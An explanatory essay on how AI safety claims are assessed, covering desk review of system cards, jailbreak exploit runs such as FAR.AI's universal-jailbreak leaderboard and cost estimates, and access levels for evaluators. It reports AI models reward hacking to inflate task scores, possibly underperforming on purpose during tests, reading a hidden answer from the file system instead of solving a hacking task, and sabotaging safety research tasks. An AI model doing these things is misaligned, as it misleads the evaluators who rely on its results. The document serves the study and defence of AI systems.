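# Levels of evidence for AI safety claims: desk review, exploit runs, sandbox tests, external peer review and deployment review

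## What is being assessed, and the five ways of assessing it

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system or its developer meets some safety condition. For example, a developer may claim that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, or that its filters catch dangerous requests. Such claims often appear in a system card, a document describing a model's properties and risks that many developers publish with the model. Customers, insurers and governments rely on these claims, but most of them cannot check them independently.

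In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "assessment" as the general word for any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or of the company behind it. In September 2026 executives of six large AI companies signed voluntary commitments that include working with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Researchers also told NPR that test results often do not predict how a system will behave in the real world. How far a result can be trusted depends a good deal on how the assessor got it.

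Suppose a developer claims that "our safeguard stops the model from giving useful help with task X", where X is dangerous. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as training it to refuse or adding a classifier that blocks certain requests. An assessor could check this claim in five ways.

- In a desk review, the assessor works from documents alone and never runs the system. They would read how the developer tested the safeguard, and ask whether those tests resembled task X and whether the results justify a word as strong as "stops".
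- An exploit run, also known as red-teaming or adversarial testing, is a deliberate attempt to break a safeguard or make a claim fail on the working system. Testers would reword requests, spread them over a long conversation or hunt for one trick that unlocks the whole subject, and record how often they got the help and how hard it was.
- In sandbox testing, testers run the system on set tasks in an isolated environment, to see what it can do and how it behaves. They might give the model the steps of task X with the safeguard on, then again with it off, and measure how far it gets each time.
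- In external peer review, experts from outside the developer judge whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim. A specialist in X could accept every test result and still object that the tests skipped the step where beginners get stuck.
- A deployment review concerns real use. The reviewer looks at what the people who approved the release knew about the safeguard, and afterwards at logs, complaints and incidents, to find out whether anyone did get help with X.

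The invented claim is vague because it doesn't say who is attacking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends testing a claim about expert misuse with the strongest credible attack within a defined budget. If the testers tried only simple prompts, their results can show only that the safeguard resists simple prompts.

### Four kinds of claim

A developer's safety claim might be that a safeguard holds, that a capability is absent, that the company followed a certain process, or that the remaining risk is low. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one can be nearly worthless for another.

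An absent capability and a working safeguard look the same from the outside, because in both cases someone asks for help with X and doesn't get it. The difference matters if the safeguard fails, because only a model that can do X could then help with it. Testers tell the two apart by weakening or removing the safeguard and checking whether the model can do X. OpenAI (2026) notes that some outside tests of its models' hacking ability use lowered safeguards for this purpose.

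As models improve, developers tend to move from claiming that a model can't do something dangerous to claiming that their safeguards stop it, and the second claim needs different evidence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes a common two-stage routine. A company first tests whether its model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

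Claims about process concern the company's conduct, such as whether the safety team tested the final version or a named executive approved the release. Attacking the model cannot show whether these claims are true, but Brundage and colleagues list sources that can, including approval emails, decision logs, board minutes and staff interviews. A true process claim may still be trivial, and their example is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, observe that few existing resources for evaluating AI address both the process of building a system and the outcomes it produces, so an assessor with a checklist for one may have none for the other.

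The broadest claim is that remaining risk is low. It depends on the model and the safeguard, and also on who will have access, how hard they will try and how much damage they would do if they succeeded.

| Kind of claim | Example | Methods that bear on it most | Methods that bear on it little |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability is absent | "The model cannot carry out task X" | Sandbox testing with safeguards lowered; desk review of the test design | Exploit runs that fail to get past the safeguard |
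| A safeguard holds | "The safeguard blocks help with task X" | Exploit runs; deployment review of real attempts | Sandbox tests in which nobody attacks |
| A process was followed | "We tested the final version before release" | Desk review of records; deployment review of the release decision | Exploit runs and sandbox tests |
| The remaining risk is low | "Releasing the model adds little danger from task X" | External peer review of the whole argument; deployment review | Any single test |

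Some claims do not fit the table well. For example, the claim that a model does not deceive its users is about what the model tends to do, and it can be true even of a model that is able to deceive. Sandbox testing is the usual approach, but OpenAI explicitly leaves open how third parties should evaluate such claims.

A developer can defend a claim of low risk with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For task X, the developer might argue that the safeguard defeats attackers below a certain level of skill, and that attackers above that level could do X without the model, so it adds little for them. The developer might also argue that it will notice and close any gap in the safeguard before many people use it. Exploit runs can supply evidence about the weaker attackers, sandbox tests can show how much the model adds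 to what an expert already knows, and deployment review can show how fast the developer has noticed and closed past gaps. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence and reasoning together support the claim. For instance, some attackers might be skilled enough to beat the safeguard but not to do X alone, and this argument doesn't cover them. The Frontier Model Forum lists flaws that reviewers commonly find in such arguments, including treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

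### What the names of the methods leave open

The methods differ in what the assessor examines (papers, the working system, or its use), what the assessor does (reads, attacks, measures or judges), who the assessor is, and when the work happens. Each method's name specifies only some of these. In a desk review, someone reads documents, but that person may or may not work for the developer. An exploit run is defined by the activity, and company staff or a government institute can carry it out before release or a year later. In an external peer review, outsiders make a judgement, which they may base on papers, their own tests, or both. One engagement can therefore be both an exploit run and an external peer review, as when outside specialists attack the safeguard and then give their verdict on the developer's claim.

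OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case of such overlap. Before launching gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious person could make it through further training. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to test this, so OpenAI did the training itself and had outside assessors review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of the changes they recommended and gave its reasons for declining the rest. This was a desk review because the assessors examined methods and results, and it was also an external peer review because they came from outside OpenAI. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had outside biology experts test a model directly. They tried their own scenarios on a version trained to answer any request, and scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI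 does not count that as red-teaming, because the experts were judging the model's usefulness rather than trying to break a particular safeguard.

Outsiders like these are third parties, meaning people or organisations separate from the developer (the first party) and, in the usual auditing sense, from its customers (the second). Separation is a matter of degree. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. The payment never depends on the result, but OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about the work. NPR reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator that takes no direct payment from AI companies, has disclosed that free use of their products gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

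Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it, or as people start using it differently.

Results from a US government pilot give some reason not to rank the methods with reading at the bottom and real use at the top. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, tested chatbots for television information, meal planning and travel in three ways: with scripted prompts, with people trying to break the chatbots' rules, and with people using them normally. It scored the results from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

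| Application | Scripted prompts | Attackers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |

Each of the three applications got its worst score from a different kind of test. The pilot was small, and the scores pool somewhat different questions for each kind of test, so the exact gaps probably mean little. But attackers found the most trouble in only one of the three applications. NIST calls these kinds of test "testing levels" and defines a level as a type of testing, without implying that the levels are ranked.

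### No standard vocabulary

These methods have no standard names. The Frontier Model Forum presents its account as a description of current practice because there are no prescribed standards. It sorts assessments by purpose: confirming the developer's work, testing the same claims by other methods, or providing expertise the developer lacks. Its "confirmation" category includes both reading a developer's test design and re-running the tests, although the first is a desk review and the second requires a working model.

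"Evaluation" is probably the least consistently used term. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a set of tasks presented to a model, and notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole exercise. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. OpenAI uses the term for a particular test within a wider assessment that may also draw on documents and interviews. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that analyses a system or the organisation operating it, which could include reading a company's board minutes.

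"Audit" has a similar problem. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses "AI audit" in its glossary for both internal and external work, whereas Brundage and colleagues define the "frontier AI audits" they propose as third-party work. More terms are coming. NIST (2026) took comments until October 6, 2026 on a draft testing framework that, according to UMBC (2026), has its own "Events", "Tools" and "Blocks". For now, an assessment's label is a weak guide to its contents, and it's safer to check what the assessors examined and did.

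### Access

What assessors can do depends on what the developer gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about the model, and time. Access to the model comes in three kinds:

- With black-box access, assessors can send the model queries and see its outputs.
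- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words.
- White-box access is full access to the system. Assessors can inspect activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

The boundaries between kinds of access are also unclear. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Charnock and colleagues allow black-box access to include reading it, while Brundage and colleagues give it as an example of grey-box access. Two teams that saw the same things could therefore report different kinds of access.

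Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that deeper access permits stronger attacks and closer study of how the model works. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, code, data and internal test results. A desk review uses this material and may involve no access to the model. The version of the model that assessors get also matters, because even black-box access to a version without refusals can reveal abilities that tests of the public version would miss.

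It is easy to overlook how much time evaluators get. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had agreed to five business days of testing OpenAI's Astra model before its release, got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Partly because evaluators' access varies so much, Brundage and colleagues have proposed AI Assurance Levels, which are labels for how much confidence an audit justifies.

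### Two ways to be wrong

An assessment can pass a false safety claim or reject a true one. Charnock and colleagues call these errors false negatives and false positives, respectively, where "negative" means that the test found no danger. In a false negative, the evaluators miss a dangerous capability. This can happen when a model refuses the test tasks and its low score looks like inability, or when it underperforms on purpose. In an exploit run, the testers may also stop too soon, and the strength of the evidence from a failed run depends on the number and quality of their attempts.

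Errors in the other direction get less attention. METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut to get credit without doing the intended work. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were removed. If a developer had claimed that the model could not reliably handle a ten-hour task, the first estimate would have been grounds for rejecting that claim, even though the corrected estimate is consistent with it.

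Accepting a false safety claim can expose the public to harm, while rejecting a true one can delay a useful system or lead the developer to add restrictions that block legitimate work. NIST's definition of a guardrail counts withholding permitted information as a failure, as well as releasing prohibited information.

Even deciding whether a failure has happened takes judgement. Annotators in the NIST pilot assessed whether a chatbot had broken its guardrail in responses involving plot spoilers, recipes and travel tips. Their uncalibrated answers were "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. It is presumably harder to decide whether an answer about task X amounts to "useful help".

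## Desk review: assessing a claim from its documents

The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of review that an assessor can do from documents alone. In a methodology review, the assessor checks whether each test measures what the developer thinks it measures, and in a holistic review, whether the conclusion follows from the results. A developer can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by running a sound test of biology knowledge and then drawing a conclusion about laboratory skill.

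Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, is a good document for trying a desk review. The model is long out of date, but Anthropic gave thresholds and scores for most of its tests, so a reader has something to check.

### Finding the claim and listing the evidence

The reviewer first writes down exactly what the developer claims. On weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model was still "sufficiently far away from the ASL-3 capability thresholds". ASL-3 is a tier of stricter protections in the company's safety policy. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

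This claim specifies an attacker and a task, but "significantly" and "sufficiently far" are vague, so the reviewer should look for numbers that define them. The claim covers four kinds of weapon, and Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological ones. It relied on government institutes for chemical risks and on a US nuclear agency for radiological and nuclear ones, and it doesn't publish the agency's results. A reader of the card can therefore check only the biological part, for which Anthropic lists six tests.

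| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Result | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draft a plan to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model | Average score of 80% with the model; also, a rise of 2.8 times or less is acceptable | 50% and 57% in two groups, about 2.1 times the scores without the model | Yes |
| Experts question the model over three days | None fixed; the experts write a judgement | Errors that would have prevented real success | Yes |
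| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 69.7% | Inconclusive |
| Virology questions with images | Consistent expert level in every subfield | Above the human baseline | Little |
| Questions on weapons knowledge | Expert level or better on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 | Yes, if the threshold is right |
| Questions on laboratory skills | Human level or better on all four tasks | Too easy to be informative; Anthropic stopped using the test to rule out danger | None |

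The conclusion depends mostly on the planning trial and the experts' judgement, so those two deserve most of the reviewer's time.

### Checking the tests and their thresholds

Methodology reviewers care most about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The Frontier Model Forum asks, for instance, whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. It raises the same doubt about capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden string of text, because a model might be good at puzzles and bad at real attacks. Reviewers also look for gaps in coverage, such as a set of tests that never requires multi-step planning, and for faults in the scoring and statistics.

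In Anthropic's planning trial, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan. One group had only the internet, while the other also had a version of the model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial could exaggerate the danger, because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic acknowledges that a real attempt also takes hands-on skill, materials, equipment and persistence. But the trial could also understate the danger, since a determined attacker would have far longer than 12 hours.

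The thresholds need similar scrutiny. Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that a fivefold improvement in a real-world trial would mean significant additional risk, and that an improvement of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable. The company adopted similar limits for the written trial. Participants without the model averaged 24% in one group and 27% in the other. Five times either figure is more than 100%, so no result could have reached the upper limit. An average of roughly 67% or 76%, depending on the group, would have reached the 2.8-fold limit, but that limit depends heavily on how well people do unaided. If they had averaged 36%, even perfect scores from everyone with the model would have been just under a 2.8-fold improvement. Anthropic's separate threshold of an 80% average avoids this problem.

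Averages can also hide important individual results. One participant with the model scored 91%, and a single capable person might be enough to cause a disaster. Anthropic responds that no participant, with or without the model, produced a convincing plan free of critical failures. This is a better argument than the average, but it depends on the graders having correctly judged which failures were critical.

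Reviewers should also check how far a score is from its threshold, given the number of trials. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic argues that the model can't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. In one test, the model had to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, and the threshold was success in 20% of trials. It succeeded in 4 of 30, or 13%, which Anthropic describes as below the threshold but close. Two more successes would have reached it. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate is about 5% to 30%, so this test alone can't show that the underlying rate was below the threshold.

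Anthropic's main software test used 42 problems that should take an engineer more than one hour, although the claim concerns tasks of two to eight hours. The model solved 23% of them on average, below the 50% threshold. If the problems were somewhat easier than the tasks in the claim, the low score is stronger evidence for Anthropic's claim that the model can't do those tasks.

### Following the argument to its conclusion

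A holistic reviewer asks what assumptions each step from result to conclusion depends on. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may select the data that suit them and dismiss the rest, argue in circles from unvalidated assumptions, or be overconfident about attackers' limits when a simple technique might get past the safeguard.

Anthropic's biological argument doesn't obviously have any of these faults, since the company reports unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. Its weak point is an assumption about practical skill. The model did well on several tests of knowledge, but Anthropic discounts those scores partly because making a weapon also takes "tacit knowledge", which people acquire by working in a laboratory. The company says it is unsure how much this matters and that some experts think the barrier is overstated. If they're right, the high scores should count for more,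 and the model was closer to the threshold than the conclusion suggests. Settling this would require evidence about how much trouble beginners have in a laboratory, which rerunning the same tests wouldn't provide.

The argument from the model's critical errors also seems to rely on the unstated assumptions that users wouldn't notice the errors and correct them with other sources, and that the testers got about as much out of the model as a skilled user could. A critique that appeared a few months later focused on the second assumption.

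### A critique of the companies' reports

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the published evaluation results of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that the companies usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

OpenAI, for instance, reported four biology tests for its model o3. It described the first as close to saturation, meaning too easy to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it did not explain why these scores put the models just short of that point or what scores would have put them past it.

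DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results for six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. OpenAI said its models did not solve professional-level hacking challenges often enough to be dangerous, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been too high.

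Stein-Perlman's other complaint is about elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability. Meta tested its models' hacking skills without letting them use tools or reason step by step. When other researchers allowed both, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The right figure depends on the claim. Someone who can easily recognise a correct answer benefits from all ten attempts, while someone who can't is closer to the 10%.

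For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic ran a modified version of four tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR built. A score of 0 matches a solution the model receives at the start, and 1 matches a human expert's solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24. Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic got 0.21 for the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet often called 3.6, while METR had earlier got 0.51 for that model on the same four tasks. The two testers' scores for the older model differed by 0.30, about ten times the 0.03 difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

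Anthropic warned in the card that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, but it did not discuss the size of the gap. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. In a companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he adds that Anthropic had as few as four trials on one task, despite large differences between trials. But he also says there that METR's way of reporting scores seems complicated and that he hasn't investigated it. Some of the gap could come from scoring, but public documents don't show how much.

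Even so, the comparison weakens Anthropic's use of the number. The company described 0.24 as well below human performance, but if another team could get 0.51 from an older model, 0.24 is probably a poor guide to the most the newer one could do. A score of 0.51 is still only about halfway to an expert's, so Anthropic's conclusion could well have been right, though with a smaller margin than its own score implied.

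Stein-Perlman calls his elicitation examples "cherry-picked" and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis, so the examples can't show how common the problem is. He also says that some of the companies' unexplained choices may be justified. A claim can be true even when the report fails to support it. He notes, for example, that Meta's models did not have dangerous hacking abilities, although Meta's argument for that conclusion was invalid.

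### What a reader can't see

The Frontier Model Forum points out that people who review a test's methodology can't catch mistakes that arise only when the test is run, and that safety documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, not how it works in practice. For example, a reviewer may read that a filter screens every request and be unable to tell that it has crashed. Re-running the developer's tests can expose some of these problems.

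The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card describes a hacking challenge in which the model was supposed to break into a vulnerable program, but instead searched the file system and found the hidden text there. Anthropic knew this because its staff reviewed some of the transcripts. Someone who saw only the score would have had no reason to doubt that the success was real.

Outside readers also can't tell what the developer has left out. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) took a more systematic approach than Stein-Perlman's by comparing recent reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. It likewise urged developers to disclose more where their reporting remains limited.

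Some omissions have good reasons. Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results on weapons because it considers them sensitive, and says it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. An argument that looks incomplete in public may be complete in private, or the missing pages may contain the worst results, and public readers can't tell which. Reviewers with more access can sometimes find out. METR (2026), for example, reviewed an unredacted Anthropic risk report and objected to its reasoning in several places.

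Such access depends largely on the company. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, examine the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, under which it publishes regular risk reports. They welcome the reports but note that Anthropic decides what to redact. The policy guarantees an independent review only if the company considers the redactions significant and the model exceeds a very high capability threshold.

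### The Nimrod safety case

An approved document can be worth very little, as an accident in military aviation shows. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire while flying over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent investigation led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and Safety Cases* that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because it started in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic suppression system.

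The Nimrod had a safety case meant to find hazards like this one. The aerospace company BAE Systems prepared the first two phases, a team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

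BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job properly. The ministry's team did not read the company's reports carefully, and later rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

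The Nimrod case is rightly used as a warning against trusting paperwork, but it is weak evidence against desk review because the people responsible for reviewing the documents hardly did so. A careful reader would presumably have asked why so many hazards were still open, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. To anyone relying on someone else's review, the reviewer's written questions and the developer's answers are much more useful than a signature.

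Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that their authors would start by looking for danger. The government rejected that change, though it accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). Britain set up the MAA to regulate military aviation after the review, and the MAA's manual on safety cases now has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

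### Flaws that tests don't reveal

Many of those who worked on the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Each further uneventful flight would have seemed to confirm this, although the duct and the refuelling system were dangerous all along. To find the mistake, someone had to examine the argument and ask whether a good flight record showed that the duct and refuelling system couldn't cause a fire.

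AI developers can make this kind of mistake even when all their test results are accurate. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, it said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Sonnet 4 did not. Stein-Perlman observes that Anthropic repeatedly described Sonnet 4 as the less capable of the two. That was true, but a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous, so further tests confirming the ranking wouldn't have shown that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities.

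Readers can also compare a developer's documents over time. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic said that it no longer considered its test of laboratory skills valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on this test and did not mention its earlier statement. Someone with only the newer document, or only the models, could not have noticed the change.

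In 2026, the Norwegian research centre Simula did a larger comparison of this kind. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google, without testing any of the models. The researchers found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They also found that Anthropic had reported some safety declines with little emphasis, under a reassuring headline. In tests by a UK government institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, working against attempts to test its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions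 in material that the model processes. Anthropic had disclosed both results in the card, so anyone who read past the headline could find them. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

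## Exploit runs: trying to make the claim fail

Testers can use an exploit run to look for weaknesses that a developer's documents don't show. They often use jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can get its model to help with a chemical weapon. One successful attack refutes the claim, however many others fail. If every attack fails, this null result supports the claim only as far as the testers searched. Ten thousand failed attempts by people trying much the same thing may be poor evidence about an attacker who tries something new.

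How much a successful exploit refutes depends on what the developer claimed. A single break by anyone refutes "nobody can break this safeguard". The claim "our safeguard stops novices" can still hold after an attack that took specialists a week, at least until someone publishes it. A claim of low risk can hold even after an easy attack, if the model's answers were wrong or attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the attacker's gain in capability matters most on the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks. A break is evidence only against the version tested, so the claim needs a new test if the developer fixes the weakness.

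Somebody has to read the answer from a reported exploit before treating it as a refutation, because the exploit may not have worked. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase from the request, and the tool's scorer had only checked for that phrase. The paper estimates that scorers of this kind catch about 90% of real successes and wrongly flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 2% of 1,000 attempts succeed, such a scorer will flag 18 of the 20 successes and 294 of the 980 failures, so only about 6% of the jailbreaks it reports will be real.

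### What determines the value of a run

The result of an exploit run depends heavily on the attackers' skill. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public jailbreaking contests, held a contest in November 2026 with 4,508 participants. They made 157,308 successful breaks, but according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, only 1,179 participants, or 26%, made any. A developer that had picked three participants at random would have had about a 40% chance of picking nobody who had made a successful break.

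The result of an exploit run also depends on how much time the testers have. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. If the team had stopped after five hours, it would presumably have reported a null result.

Testers with more access can search for exploits more efficiently. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave American and British government testers unprotected versions of its models, documents about its safeguards and live scores from its classifiers. The testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. They found several universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques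 that get a model to comply with most harmful requests in a whole domain. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the one vulnerability. If testers with this much help found nothing, that would be much stronger evidence for the safeguards than the same result from outsiders who had to guess. But their successes are weaker evidence about what an ordinary criminal could do, since a criminal can't see the classifier scores.

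Results also depend on which safeguards are on. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning off and 43% with it on. A customer who read only one of these figures could easily be using the model in the other mode.

Finally, the testers have to decide what counts as success, which could range from one harmful answer in a thousand attempts to a technique that works almost every time. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Developers have mostly compared their safeguards with their own earlier ones, which is little help to anyone choosing between companies.

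### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested four companies' leading models against the same set of attacks. FAR.AI started from 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It adapted most of the blocks from papers, code repositories and online forums rather than copying them, because companies tend to patch the exact wording of well-known attacks. FAR.AI then assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

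The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and the other half stated a harmful purpose more plainly. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%).

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI screened them. It tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least 4. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half, and used all 72 requests only for attacks that passed both screens. The screening probably lost few good attacks, because one that works on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing the first screen.

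| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Random and expert-guided attacks did well in the same domains, so the expert mostly found better ways to exploit the same weak points. Low-effort random testing therefore seems a good way to find where a weak model is weakest, but it is a poor guide to how often a competent attacker would succeed.

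The results were better for biology, where FAR.AI's cost tables list no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's outer filters help explain this. When FAR.AI sent requests without a jailbreak, the filters blocked at least 97% of the biological ones before the model answered, but none of those about explosives, cyberattacks or radiological and nuclear weapons. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse, in the other four domains. A developer's claim that its safeguards have improved may therefore be true in only one domain.

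FAR.AI turned the same attacks into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must resist the listed techniques and their combinations well enough that no known or easily discovered one reliably produces actionable help in these domains. A model that fails is less secure than it could be, because other developers already block these attacks with publicly described methods. Passing shows only that the model resisted a set of common attacks, and FAR.AI says explicitly that this doesn't make it secure.

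FAR.AI is independent of the four companies, but its chief executive, Adam Gleave, a co-author of the report, has written that it does pre-release testing for many leading developers. Before publication, FAR.AI showed all the companies an unredacted version of the report so that they could correct factual errors.

### Checking the prices

FAR.AI's headline finding was that one universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and would probably cost more than $14,200 on the other two models. These figures don't all measure the same thing.

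The two low prices are averages from the random search. FAR.AI divided what it spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so it must have spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That method gives no answer for a model with no jailbreaks. For those, Timm and colleagues imagined a thrifty attacker who tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it unless it works on at least half, and confirms the survivors on about 100. In simplified form, the expected cost is:

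price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds

The researchers also adjusted for near-identical jailbreaks. Where nothing had worked, they used the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence, which gives the lowest plausible cost.

They made the same calculation for the two models that did break, and the prices come out higher than in the headline. These are the results for the median domain:

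| Model | Simple average | Attacker who screens first | Attacker who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $164 | $925 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $393 | $3,300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No average possible | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

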